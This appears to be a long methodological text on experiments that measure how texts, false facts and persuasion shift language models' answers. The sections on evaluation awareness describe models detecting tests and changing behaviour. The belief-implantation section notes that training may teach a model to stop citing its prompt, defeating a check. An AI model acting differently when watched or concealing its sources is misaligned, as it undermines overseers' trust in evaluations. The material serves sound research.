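In experiments on people, one of the strongest checks is the obfuscated follow-up, a second survey that looks like an unrelated study. Haaland and Roth had a market research company invite their earlier respondents with a generic message that mentioned only the pay and the length. The second survey had a different consent form and began with questions about demographics and unrelated issues. Neither the treated group nor the control group received information this time, so they had little reason to guess differently about what the researchers wanted. If the treated group still answered differently, the information had probably had a lasting effect.

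A follow-up works with people because they remember the information. A model in a new session no longer has the text, so a follow-up would show no effect, however much the text had changed the model's earlier answers.

The later question therefore has to come while the text is still in the context, disguised as part of a different request. For example, the model might read the essay, translate a recipe, correct a spreadsheet formula, and then help a city employee decide which events to approve. The control conversation would contain the same tasks, with a placebo text in place of the essay. This design makes the connection between the essay and the question less obvious, but the essay is still in the context, so the model can use it as a clue. Switching on a memory feature would allow the question to be asked in a new session, but the result would depend on what the memory system had saved.

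The decline that Wu and colleagues found over twelve simulated months came from changing the date in the prompt. In each follow-up, they told the model, "It is now [follow-up month]", and asked again for an inflation forecast, without mentioning the first survey. Something from the original treatment must still have influenced the early follow-ups, because otherwise there would have been no effect to measure.

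GPT-4.1 may have been imitating a person who forgets, or it may have treated a year-old inflation figure as of little use for predicting inflation in the coming year. A follow-up that has a later date but states that the figure is still current would help distinguish these explanations.

### When the model recognises a test

People may behave differently when they know they are being observed. Fish and colleagues (November 2026) describe evaluation awareness as the closest equivalent of this observer effect in models. A model that suspects it is being tested may adjust its behaviour, whether or not it mentions the suspicion. They consider this harder to detect and control for than in people, because the boundary between the laboratory and real life is less clear for a model. They also note that standard questionnaires are almost certainly in the training data, and that nobody knows how much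 this compromises the results.

There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. Wang and colleagues cite two 2025 studies which found that leading models could detect evaluation settings and infer the intended task, and that this changed their behaviour. In an information experiment, though, recognition matters only if it affects the treated and control answers differently, and a recognition rate alone doesn't measure that difference.

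Fish and colleagues found evidence both for and against taking test answers at face value. When they offered models a choice between a gamble for $10 and a smaller certain payment, many models treated it as a math problem and chose the option with the higher expected value. Models that behaved differently elsewhere gave nearly the same answers. Differences between the models appeared only at stakes of $1,000 or more, so the familiar form of the question had apparently hidden them.

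On the other hand, models that scored as risk-tolerant on a questionnaire also tended to give riskier advice on human-written dilemmas. If their questionnaire answers were purely a response to being tested, there should have been no such link. But a correlation across models can't reveal a change they all share. If recognising a test made every model ten points more cautious, their ranking would stay the same.

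The most direct check is to run the treatment and control in two forms. One looks like a survey, with numbered items and a rating scale, and the other looks like a message from a user who needs help with a decision. Suppose the essay lowers support by 15 points in the survey and by 6 in the message. The 9-point gap could come from the model recognising a test or from some other difference between the two prompts. Asking fresh copies of the model how likely each prompt is to be a test would show whether the forms differ in the intended way. Telling the model that this is not a test is a poor substitute, because ordinary users rarely say so.

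### Does the belief spread, and does it survive a challenge?

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a study of implanting false facts in models, offers further checks. It measures "belief depth" by testing whether a model applies a fact to related problems, whether it defends the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the fact resembles its activity for true statements. The study compares facts placed in the system prompt with facts taught by further training on thousands of invented documents. It mainly used Llama 3.3 70B, and its 24 facts ranged from plausible news to an altered law of gravity.

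#### Related questions

One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these requests mentioned the false fact. In the street performance example, a researcher could ask how many first-aid workers the city should hire. The model's answer should change if its estimate of the accident risk has changed.

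Models with the fact in their prompt generally passed this test, except when the fact was wildly implausible. Such questions can therefore detect a model that only repeats a claim, but they are much less able to detect one that consistently acts as if the claim were true without believing it. For example, a model playing a baker who uses 450°F would write the same oven code as a model that believed 450°F was correct.

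#### Challenges

Training and prompting differed more under pressure. Slocum and colleagues told models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles, asked them to find errors in a text that contained the implanted fact, and had another model argue against them for four turns. Models usually kept facts taught by training but often abandoned facts that came only from the prompt.

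When a model abandons a claim after being challenged, Slocum and colleagues take this as a sign that its underlying belief hadn't changed. That is plausible for a false fact that contradicts the model's training, but the challenge is also new context. A model that had reasonably trusted a document should change its answer on learning that the document is unreliable, and an obedient model will drop any claim when someone objects to it. A fairer test challenges true and false claims equally. If the model gives up both at the same rate, the test has measured how easily the model yields to objections.

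#### Internal activity

If a model's answers can't distinguish belief from compliance, a researcher with access to its internal activations can examine those. Slocum and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use these activations to tell true statements from false ones. It usually classified the false facts from the prompt as true. A second kind of probe, trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods, could still separate most of them from genuine knowledge. In the paper's introduction, the researchers conclude from the internal evidence that the prompted model "knows" the facts are false, but in discussing the probes they caution that a difference in representation doesn't necessarily mean disbelief. It could reflect a difference in style between invented and ordinary documents, for example.

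Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found stronger signs of compliance in Qwen3-8B, a small model. When its prompt contained a false fact, the model acted on it in 30% of answers, but it did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8%. They also translated the model's intermediate activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong", which appeared far more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained none. The model seemed to represent the fact as false even while processing text that treated it as true.

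Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about thousands of other false facts, each paired with a prompt stating the fact. With 10,000 training facts, the share of answers that used a new false fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86% on simple questions, and the words for falsehood became rare. Further training that penalised mentioning the prompt reduced citations again. They warn that this step may have only taught the model not to mention its source, which would make citations useless as a test.

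Counting citations takes little effort and works even when the developer keeps the model's internals private. But the counts can mislead when the information is true and new, because a model that forecasts 5% inflation "according to the central bank" may be using the forecast as it should. Sutradhar and Roger found more citations for events after the model's training cutoff, which they attribute to the model having no earlier knowledge of them. A phrase such as "if we accept the provided facts" is better evidence of compliance than the name of a source.

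### When compliance belongs in the estimate

One reasonable objection to all these checks is that the reason a model gives way to users' stated opinions makes no difference to them, since they get the changed answer either way. Atwell and colleagues take a similar view of probabilities, which they treat as commitments in the model's behaviour. They argue that a model whose stated probabilities don't follow the evidence can't support decisions well, even if it is internally consistent.

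The objection is right when the estimand is the effect of a context on the answers that users actually receive:

effect = average answer to users' requests with the context − average answer to the same requests without it

Suppose customers often paste in a news article and say they agree with it. The model's support for some policy falls by 20 points when they do, but by only 12 when the same article appears as a document without a user's opinion. A company that wants to know what answers its customers will get should report the 20-point drop, since subtracting the 8-point difference would understate the effect. A researcher who claims that the model learns from news articles should start from the 12-point drop, then check how much of it is a demand effect.

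Even the company should exclude some kinds of compliance. Its customers' requests don't contain a researcher's hints or look like a psychology questionnaire, so any shift in the model's answers caused by those features is still an error. The simplest way to exclude these shifts is to run the experiment on real customer requests, with their original opinions and phrasing.

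## How effects differ by model, subject, prior and wording

An average effect near zero can mean that a text did nothing, or that it moved some models one way and others the opposite way. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried to talk six models out of correct answers over four rounds of conversation. In one version, a note gave the persuader a supervisory role. The table shows the percentage of medical questions on which the persuasion did not turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

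| Model | Without the note | With the note | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.9 | 42.1 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.7 | 2.4 | −10.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5 | 1.6 | +0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7 | 21.4 | +16.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.8 | 26.3 | −2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 17.2 | 14.3 | −2.9 |

The note about the persuader's status made Llama 3.3 70B easier to persuade and Mistral 7B harder, but the average change is less than 0.1 percentage points. A researcher who reported only the average would conclude that status made no difference. Researchers call effects that vary across models, subjects, priors or wordings heterogeneous effects. When the effect of one factor depends on another, as the effect of the note depends on the model, the two factors interact.

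### What the researcher can and cannot assign

The researcher chooses which prompts contain the note, so any difference in the model's responses beyond chance is an effect of the note. The same goes for the wording of a claim. But a researcher can't assign a size to an existing model, or make a trivia question medical while keeping everything else about it the same. An experiment can therefore show that a text moves one model more than another, but not which of the many differences between the models is responsible.

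Huang and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen 2.5 under plain persuasion. The 7B model scored 49.3% on their measure of robustness, and the 72B model scored 32.5%. They argue that comparing two models from one family isolates scale, because the architecture and training data are the same. But they also suggest that the larger model may be more agreeable because it had more alignment training, in which case the models differ in more than size. Most of the gap comes from one subject, judging whether social media posts were hateful, where the larger model scored 19.6% and the smaller one 61.1%. The larger model also scored lower on medicine (17.2% against 28.8%) but slightly higher on general knowledge (60.7% against 57.9%).

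Prior confidence raises the same problem. When Huang and colleagues had models rate their confidence from 0 to 5, answers with lower initial confidence were more likely to change. Low confidence may make a model easier to persuade, but it may also be easier to argue convincingly for the wrong answer on questions that leave a model unsure.

A researcher can avoid this problem by setting the prior. Before the persuasion starts, the researcher randomly gives the model either two or eight reliable reports that support the correct answer. If the model resists longer after eight reports, the extra reports are the cause. Confidence from training might still work differently from confidence from reports in the context.

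### Nineteen ways to state a falsehood

The most detailed evidence on wording comes from Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*. They took 3,458 facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France", replaced each correct answer with a false one, and stated each falsehood in 19 ways, for a total of 65,702 expressions.

| Aspect | Kinds of expression | Example |
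|---|---|---|
| Form | Plain statement, presupposition, supposition, counterfactual, conditional, command, question | "Remember that London is the capital of France." |
| Source | Authority, another person's belief, hearsay | "According to Wikipedia, the capital of France is London." |
| Certainty | Strong, weak | "The capital of France might be London." |
| Tone | Formal, informal, sarcastic, social media, child-directed, emotional, poetic | "London's totally France's capital, duh." |

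The tests covered 18 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, all small by current standards. They included three sizes from each of the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with a base version (a plain text predictor) and an instruction-trained version of each size.

After each false claim, they asked a model whether Paris is the capital and, in another prompt, whether London is. The model accepted the claim only if it answered no to Paris and yes to London. It kept its original answer if it said yes to Paris and no to London. Requiring both answers prevents a model that tends to say "no" from appearing to accept claims. Du and colleagues also left out any fact that a model got wrong before it saw the false claim. They then calculated

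context-following rate = claims accepted / (claims accepted + original answers kept)

Because this formula ignores inconsistent pairs of answers, it can distort comparisons. Suppose a model sees 1,000 claims worded as commands, accepts 300, keeps its original answer for 300 and contradicts itself on 400. The formula gives a rate of 50%. When the same claims are worded as plain statements, the model accepts 400 and keeps its original answer for 600, a rate of 40%. The rate is higher for commands, even though the model accepted fewer of them. Publishing the share of inconsistent pairs for each wording would show whether this happened.

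#### Which wordings worked

Du and colleagues averaged each wording's rank across the 18 models and compared the average with 1,000 random shuffles. Commands, emotional appeals and appeals to authority ranked significantly higher than chance, and weakly worded claims ranked significantly lower. The paper's opening figure also lists formal wording as effective and reports of another person's belief as ineffective.

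Testing 19 wordings creates many opportunities for a false positive. If wording made no difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. Du and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that a researcher calls significant. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

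*p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × *k*/*m*

The *k* smallest p-values then count as significant. Suppose the four smallest of 19 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.020, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for the first four are 0.0026, 0.0053, 0.0079 and 0.0105, so the first three results are significant. The fourth is not, although it would have been if it were the only test.

The correction doesn't account for how closely related the 18 models are. Six are Qwen3 models, for example, and probably share much of their training data, so a wording that works on all six has not passed six independent tests.

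Ranks also say nothing about size. A wording could come first in every model with a lead of only one percentage point.

Some of the wordings change more than the style of a claim. "The capital of France might be London" is a weaker claim than "The capital of France is London", so it is reasonable for a model to give it less weight. One published example of an emotional appeal, "Just accept the goddamn truth that London is the capital of France!", is also a command. To separate the effect of emotion from the effect of commanding, a researcher could write each claim in four versions: a calm statement, a calm command, an emotional statement and an emotional command. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they varied only one aspect at a time.

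#### Size and instruction training

In most pairs, the instruction-trained model followed false claims less often than its base version. Qwen3-8B was an exception, and its rate was 10.6% higher after instruction training. Both versions start from the same parameters, so comparing them supports a causal claim better than comparing models of different sizes does. The comparison shows the effect of everything the developer did after the initial training, which may include safety training as well as training to follow instructions.

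Larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less often than smaller ones, while the instruction-trained Qwen3 models followed them often at every size. Huang and colleagues found a similar split in older models. The large Llama was more robust than the small one (21.7% against 3.5%), but the large Qwen was less robust than its smaller counterpart. The two studies used different tasks, so their similar results make it more plausible that the effect of size depends on the model family.

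But the experiment tested each model only on facts it could already recall, and larger models can probably recall more of the obscure ones. If context overrides obscure facts more easily, this would make larger models look more susceptible to context than they are. Comparing the models on facts that all of them can recall would remove the problem.

### The same strategy on different models

Huang and colleagues used 1,236 yes-or-no questions. In their baseline, GPT-4o wrote arguments for the wrong answer using repetition, logic, credibility and emotion. The baseline therefore already includes persuasion, and the experiment has no condition in which the model answers again without seeing an argument. Its comparisons measure what a strategy adds to an argument, but not how much of the baseline loss would have occurred anyway.

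They added six strategies to these arguments. Two presented the persuader as a member of the model's own group or as a supervisor. Two had GPT-4o rewrite the arguments, either more politely or with statistics. The last two used the system prompt to give the model low self-esteem or a confirmation bias. After every round, they checked the model's answer with a separate yes-or-no question, which they left out of the conversation.

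Their measure of robustness is 100 minus the percentage of questions on which the model went from right to wrong by the fourth round. The published formula divides by all questions, including those the model got wrong at the start. A model that starts with fewer right answers has fewer that can turn wrong, so it can look more robust.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest average robustness in the baseline, at 71.7%, and Llama 3.2 3B the lowest, at 3.5%. Averaged over the models, robustness was 43.5% on general knowledge, 37.7% on hate speech and 18.0% on medicine. Huang and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, to exclude weak priors. But a question that is easy for GPT-4o may be hard for Mistral 7B, while GPT-4o-mini, from the same developer as GPT-4o, is probably more likely to be confident on the same questions. Differences in prior confidence may therefore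 partly explain both the ranking of the models and the low figure for medicine. Measuring each model's prior on every question would allow comparisons between equally confident answers.

The details of Mistral's results suggest that the supervisor note did not work through authority. The table gives its robustness under each strategy.

| Strategy | General knowledge | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.9 | 4.7 |
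| Member of the same group | 25.8 | 23.8 |
| Supervisor | 27.4 | 21.4 |
| Polite rewriting | 21.7 | 23.6 |
| Rewriting with statistics | 23.9 | 21.5 |
| Low self-esteem | 11.1 | 6.5 |
| Confirmation bias | 11.8 | 5.5 |

All four strategies that changed the conversation made Mistral harder to persuade, by 13 to 19 points, while the two that changed the system prompt had little effect. Perhaps adding almost anything to the arguments, or rewriting them in almost any way, would have helped Mistral resist. A placebo note, such as one giving the day of the week the persuader wrote the message, would test this. Without that test, the result shows that the strategies affected Mistral and Llama 3.3 70B differently, but not that the two models respond differently to authority.

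Low self-esteem lowered GPT-4o-mini's robustness by an average of 19.2 points but changed the average for each of the other five models by less than six points.

Asking for confidence scores also had mixed effects. Huang and colleagues conclude that it makes models more vulnerable, because average robustness fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 24% of the time. Some individual changes were large. GPT-4o-mini's robustness fell by 18.7 points on average, while Mistral's baseline score on general knowledge rose by 36.3 points. The average is therefore little help in deciding whether to ask a particular model for confidence scores.

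### Room to move

The direction in which a text pushes a model can also matter. Geng and colleagues found that conservative books shifted models' political answers more than progressive books did. They think this is likely because the models leaned progressive to begin with, which left more room to move towards conservative answers.

GPT-5, for example, first gave the conservative answer to 11 of the 51 questions, so progressive texts could persuade it on only those 11, and conservative texts on the other 40. Its answers shifted by 7.2 points after conservative texts and 1.4 points after progressive ones, a fivefold difference. Dividing each shift by the share of answers that could change gives persuasion rates of about 9% and 6.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

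In log-odds, however, the gap remains (0.38 against 0.08). The two measures give different results because they are based on different assumptions about how a text works. The persuasion rate treats a text as converting some fraction of the answers that disagree with it, so four times as many opposing answers means four times as many changes. Log-odds treat a text as shifting a preference along a continuous scale. On that scale, two small, equal shifts in opposite directions from the same starting point change the share of answers by almost the same number of percentage points, so the starting point can't explain the difference.

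One set of questions with a progressive starting point can't settle which assumption is right. The researcher also needs questions on which the model starts out conservative. A conservative text on a question with 20% conservative answers has as much room as a progressive text on a question with 80%. If room explains the asymmetry, the two texts should produce equal shifts on average. With many questions, the researcher can estimate

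shift towards the text's side = *a* + *b* · room + *c* · *C* + error

where room is the share of initial answers on the other side and *C* is 1 for conservative texts and 0 for progressive ones. A value of *c* near zero would support the explanation that Geng and colleagues give. A clearly positive *c* would mean that conservative texts move answers further even with equal room, perhaps because the chosen books argue better or contain more that is new to the model. The room and the prior used to calculate the shift should come from separate runs, because otherwise regression to the mean will look like an effect of room.

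Geng and colleagues gave models excerpts of 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens from two conservative and two progressive books. Longer excerpts from the conservative books generally produced larger shifts, whereas the progressive books shifted answers early or not at all. The progressive books may soon have had few answers left to change, but four books are too few to rule out that something else about them explains the difference.

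### Dividing an effect among the parts of a prompt

A prompt may contain several pieces of information whose effects interact. In the Bank of England study, Anesti and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo separate inflation figures for food and restaurants, energy, and everything else. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to work out how much each figure contributed to the answer. A figure's Shapley value is the average change in the answer from adding it to the prompt, taken over every order in which the figures could be added.

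The table gives invented answers for a prompt with two parts.

| Prompt contains | Inflation estimate |
|---|---|
| Neither figure | 2% |
| High food inflation | 6% |
| High energy inflation | 3% |
| Both | 10% |

If the food figure comes first, it raises the estimate from 2% to 6%. If it comes second, it raises the estimate from 3% to 10%. Averaging the two orders for each part gives

food = ½(6 − 2) + ½(10 − 3) = 5.5 points

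energy = ½(3 − 2) + ½(10 − 6) = 2.5 points

The two values add up to 8 points, the full difference between the prompt with both figures and the prompt with neither. The separate effects, 4 points for food and 1 for energy, add up to 5. The other 3 points appear only when the prompt contains both figures, and the Shapley method splits them equally. The equal split is a convention and can't be derived from the data, so the researcher should publish the four averages as well. Each added part doubles the number of prompt versions, so three parts need eight and ten parts need 1,024.

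In the Bank's main scenario, food prices had risen by 17%, restaurant prices by 9.8%, energy by 88% and everything else by 5%. Relative to zero inflation, food and restaurants contributed 6.18 points to the model's estimate, energy 2.79 and everything else 1.76. These add up to 10.73, but the paper gives their sum as 11.73, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

Energy contributed only 1.74 points when Anesti and colleagues varied it alone. They attribute its larger contribution in the Shapley calculation to an interaction, with high food and energy inflation together raising the estimate by more than the sum of their separate effects. But some of the increase could come from the different starting points, because the one-at-a-time method held the other parts at historical averages, while the Shapley calculation set absent parts to zero.

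#### Food prices and unexplained kinks

Anesti and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5-turbo's sensitivity to each component of inflation with that component's weight in the official price index. Food and restaurants make up 17% of the index, so a one-point rise in their inflation should raise overall inflation by about 0.17 points. It raised the model's estimate by 0.68 points, four times as much. The model's response to energy inflation was about 3.6 times what energy's weight implies.

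People also overreact to food prices, and the paper treats this as a similarity between the model and the public. But in the Bank's household survey, perceived inflation rose by about 0.31 points for each point of food and restaurant inflation, less than half the model's response. The comparison is rough because the survey estimate comes from changes in survey averages over the years rather than from an experiment.

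The model's estimate hardly changed as the inflation figure for everything else, which makes up 79% of the index, rose from 0 to 2%. Above 2%, the estimate rose by 0.77 points for every point, almost exactly what the index weight implies. Anesti and colleagues found no reason for the change at 2%. Rounding is unlikely to explain all of it, because most of the answer options were only one point wide. The model may have treated anything up to the Bank's 2% target as normal, but the experiment did not test this. The estimate also stopped rising steadily with food inflation when food inflation was very high. Anesti and colleagues conclude that the model has no consistent understanding of consumer price inflation.

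Kinks in the response make it risky to generalise from a single change in the information. Raising the figure for everything else from 1% to 2% would have almost no effect, while raising it from 3% to 4% would have a large one. Testing at least four or five values, including ordinary ones, would reveal a flat stretch that comparing two extremes would miss.

### Planning a test for differences

Six models, three subjects and six strategies make 108 combinations, and some will stand out by chance. Before the experiment, the researcher should therefore write down which differences to test, in which direction, and on which scale. The scale matters because an interaction in percentage points can disappear in log-odds. A text that raises agreement from 50% to 60% in one model and from 90% to 93% in another moves both by about 0.4 in log-odds.

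Researchers can still search for unexpected differences if they label the search as exploratory. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports such a search in experiments where an AI tried to argue people into or out of a conspiracy theory. The researchers used a causal forest, an algorithm that searches for groups with different treatment effects. They state that they preregistered this analysis as exploratory in two of the four studies, but did not preregister pooling all four.

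The forest estimated the difference between arguing for the theory and arguing against it, because the studies had no group without persuasion. As with any active control, that difference doesn't show how far each set of arguments moved people, so the researchers also modelled the effect of each separately.

To show that two effects differ, the researcher has to test the difference itself. Suppose an essay moves one model by 10 points and another by 6, each with a standard error of 4. The first effect is statistically significant and the second isn't, so it is tempting to conclude that only the first model responds. But the test of the difference is

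*z* = (10 − 6) / √(4² + 4²) = 0.7

which is far below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The data are compatible with the same effect in both models.

Geng and colleagues properly tested whether the effect of persuasion technique depends on the model. Compared with open debate, citing respected figures raised GPT-5's rate of changed answers by 9.7 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 9.8. These effects average almost zero, but the interaction, which is the difference between them, is 19.5 points. Across all five persuasion techniques and debate, they found that the effect of technique on stated beliefs depended on the model (*p* = 0.0085), but they found no significant interaction for actions (*p* = 0.49).

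The correction for multiple tests should cover every comparison the researcher looked at, including those left out of the paper. Testing 19 wordings separately in 18 models would mean 342 tests, of which about 17 would be significant at the 5% level even if wording had no effect.

The largest of many estimates is also likely to be too large, because estimates inflated by chance are more likely to rank first. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove this bias, but estimating the effect again on new data can. The researcher can set aside half of the questions at the start, use the other half to find the most effective wording, and then estimate its effect on the questions set aside. The two halves should cover different facts, since reusing the same facts would repeat whatever was unusual about them. If the claim is about commands in general, the test also needs newly written commands,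 because "Remember that" might work when "Accept that" does not. The researcher should cluster the new estimate's standard errors by item, since answers to the same question are related.

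## Sampling, repeated runs and statistical error

Suppose a researcher asks a model about the street performance 1,000 times, and the model supports it in 620 of the runs. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so another 1,000 runs would probably give a similar result. But all the runs use one model and one prompt, so they give no information about other questions, other wordings of the same question, or other models.

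The measured effect of a text can vary for at least five reasons.

| Source of variation | Example | How to sample it |
|---|---|---|
| Run | The model answers an identical prompt differently | Repeat the prompt in new conversations |
| Paraphrase | "Allow" and "permit" get different answers | Write several versions of each question |
| Item | The text changes answers about noise but not about safety | Use more questions |
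| Treatment text | One essay argues better than another | Use several essays |
| Model version | An update makes the model more stubborn | Test several models, or limit the claim to one |

Repeated runs are enough to show that one essay changes one model's answer to one question. Showing that political essays change the beliefs of language models requires several essays, questions and models, as well as repeated runs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that with only one answer per prompt, random variation between runs can look like an effect of the prompt.

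### More questions or more runs

Suppose the researcher asks *K* questions, each *n* times with the text and *n* times without it, and averages the effects. The variance of that average is roughly

σ²/*K* + 2*p*(1 − *p*)/(*Kn*)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true effect from question to question, and *p* is the share of runs in which the model picks a given option. The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from randomness between runs. Extra runs shrink only the second.

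With 30 questions, a σ of 0.30, answers near 50/50 and three runs per condition, the variance is 0.09/30 + 0.5/90 = 0.0086, and the standard error is its square root, 0.092. The table compares this with other designs.

| Questions | Runs per condition | Answers per condition | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 90 | 0.092 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.056 |
| 30 | Unlimited | – | 0.055 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.051 |
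| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.014 |

Asking 100 questions three times each gives a more precise estimate than asking 30 questions 100 times each, and requires a tenth as many answers. Reading the token probabilities directly is equivalent to unlimited runs, so with 30 questions it still can't bring the standard error below 0.055.

A researcher who treats the 3,000 answers per condition as independent would drop the first term and report a standard error of √(0.5/3,000), or 0.013. An estimated effect of 10 points would then be 7.7 standard errors from zero, when it is really only 1.8. If the text had no average effect across questions in general, this mistake would still produce a significant result about 65% of the time. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes the error with a formula from survey sampling by Kish. Grouped observations inflate the variance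 by a factor of

1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

where ρ is the share of the variation that lies between groups. Here ρ is 0.09/0.59, or about 0.15, and the factor is about 16. The 3,000 pairs of answers are worth about 186 independent ones.

The simplest correct way to get the standard error is to calculate the effect on each question, then divide the standard deviation of those effects by √*K*. That standard deviation already includes both real differences between questions and noise from the runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends question-level differences for comparing two models on a benchmark, where the same problem arises.

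### Treating the chosen words as the whole language

In 1973, Clark warned that psychologists were treating the words they happened to choose as if they were the whole language. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies this warning to claims about GPT-4 and retells Clark's thought experiment, in which two experimenters compare nouns with verbs using different random selections of words. Each can find a clear difference that holds only for their own words, and the two differences can even point in opposite directions. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that in extreme cases false positives were at least ten times as common as they should have been.

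Some psychologists thought the warning went too far. Schuurman (2011) summarises a reply by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who argued that matching or counterbalancing the words across conditions removes much of the bias. An experiment on a model can match its questions perfectly by asking each one both with and without the text. Differences in the model's starting answers, such as 90% support on one question and 20% on another, then don't matter. But matching doesn't help with variation in the text's effect, which σ measures. For example, the text might move the first answer by 40 points and the second by none.

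The same distinction matters in mixed-effects models, the regressions that *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes as the usual remedy. These models treat questions as a random sample from a larger population. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives a minimal version with a random intercept, or separate average level, for each question and each session. It adds that the effect of the condition may also need to vary, which requires a random slope. An experiment that asks every question in both conditions usually needs the slope. With intercepts alone, the 30-question example would give a standard error close to the mistaken 0.013.

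That figure is sometimes correct, though. If a company's chatbot answers exactly 30 questions and the company wants to know the average effect on those 30, there is no larger population, so σ drops out.

Treatment texts need the same care. Geng and colleagues reported that the share of answers GPT-5 changed after reading one of seven conservative works ranged from 2.0% for Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* to 31.4% for *Mandate for Leadership*. If a researcher had used only one of these works, their conclusion about conservative books would have depended heavily on which one they chose, no matter how many questions they asked.

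The sample usually includes fewer models than anything else. Standard methods for grouped data work badly with few groups, in this case models, and *GYROval* gives the usual minimum as about 50. It reports that with 11 to 20 models, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8 to 12% of the time. Few studies can test 50 models, and many of those models would be closely related. It is often more sensible to report each model separately and make no claim about models in general.

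### The same personas in every condition

Random assignment can by chance put more personas who expect high inflation in one group than in the other. Wu and colleagues avoided this imbalance by using identical personas in the treatment and control groups. They prove that this design never increases the variance of the average effect compared with simple randomisation.

The proof divides the personas into types, such as college graduates over 60 in the Midwest. Suppose there are *N* answers, half in each group, and type *h* makes up a share *w*ₕ of the population. Simple randomisation adds this term to the variance:

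(2/*N*) · Σ *w*ₕ[(μₕₜ − μₜ)² + (μₕ꜀ − μ꜀)²]

Here μₕₜ is the average treated answer for type *h*, μₜ is the average treated answer overall, and the other two are the same averages for the control group. A sum of squares can't be negative, so simple randomisation can at best equal the matched design. It does so when the types all give the same average answers, and the difference also vanishes as the sample grows without limit. (The paper prints the factor as 1/*N*. With half of the answers in each group it should be 2/*N*, but the conclusion is the same.)

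Using the same personas in both groups can make the standard error much smaller. Suppose half of the personas expect 3% inflation on average and half expect 7%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point within each type, and the text affects both types equally. With 100 answers per group, the standard error of the estimated effect is 0.32 points under simple randomisation and 0.14 points when both groups use the same personas.

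The proof covers imbalance between the two groups, but not chance variation in which 200 personas Wu and colleagues drew. They reused these personas in every wave, so any peculiarity of the draw affected all the waves. This may be why the correlation between the model's responses and inflation dropped when they drew new personas.

GPT-4.1 wrote every answer, so the 200 personas are not independent. If the model trusts central banks more than people do, all 200 personas probably share that trust, and adding another thousand wouldn't reveal the problem. When Wu and colleagues switched to a newer model, the correlation for the Federal Reserve's forecast fell from 0.85 to 0.42, and the one for its inflation target fell from 0.73 to 0.38. They note that their simulation needed only about 1% of the human survey's sample. That is a fair comparison of cost, but although the 200 answers measure GPT-4.1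 precisely, their accuracy about American households depends on how well the model imitates those households.

### What the tests in the belief-shift study can support

Geng and colleagues report two main tests, and in both cases it takes some arithmetic to establish what they counted as an observation.

The first is a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4 across debate and five persuasion techniques. Its effect size is partial eta squared, the variation due to a factor divided by the sum of that variation and the error variation. For the difference between the two models, it was 0.99 for stated beliefs and 1.00 for ratings of agreement. Both values are far above 0.14, which already counts as a large effect in psychology.

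The paper doesn't name the unit of analysis, but the published numbers nearly settle it. For a comparison of two models,

partial eta squared = *F*/(*F* + *d*)

where *F* is the test statistic and *d*, the error degrees of freedom, is the number of units minus one. If there were three units, *d* is 2, and the formula reduces to (1 − *p*)². The reported *p*-values for stated beliefs, ratings and actions are 0.0028, 0.0000728 and 0.1154, which give 0.994, 0.9999 and 0.78. The paper reports 0.99, 1.00 and 0.78. With the 60 questions as units, a *p*-value of 0.0028 would go with a partial eta squared of only about 0.14.

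So the three units were almost certainly the three runs of the whole question set. Averaging over 60 questions removes most of the noise before the test, and every run uses the same questions, so little error remains and partial eta squared is close to 1. The test supports the claim that GPT-5 would again change more of its answers than Claude in a repeat with the same questions, but it can't show that the difference would hold for other questions. The same limit applies to the interaction between model and technique, which also rests on three runs.

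The second test, for the reading task, is a chi-square test on 2,184 observations. It compares how often GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 changed their answers, and gives a *p*-value of about 2 × 10⁻²⁵. An appendix mentions 39 answers per text, which would account for the number of observations (4 models × 14 texts × 39 answers = 2,184). The survey had 51 questions, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the other 12.

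The choice of questions makes a big difference. GPT-5 changed 5.3% of its answers on the 39 questions. The paper's main table gives 13.5% for all 51, although the separate figures for the 14 texts average only 10.4%. If the 39 are a subset from the same runs, even the 10.4% average implies that GPT-5 changed about 27% of its answers to the other 12, five times the rate for the 39.

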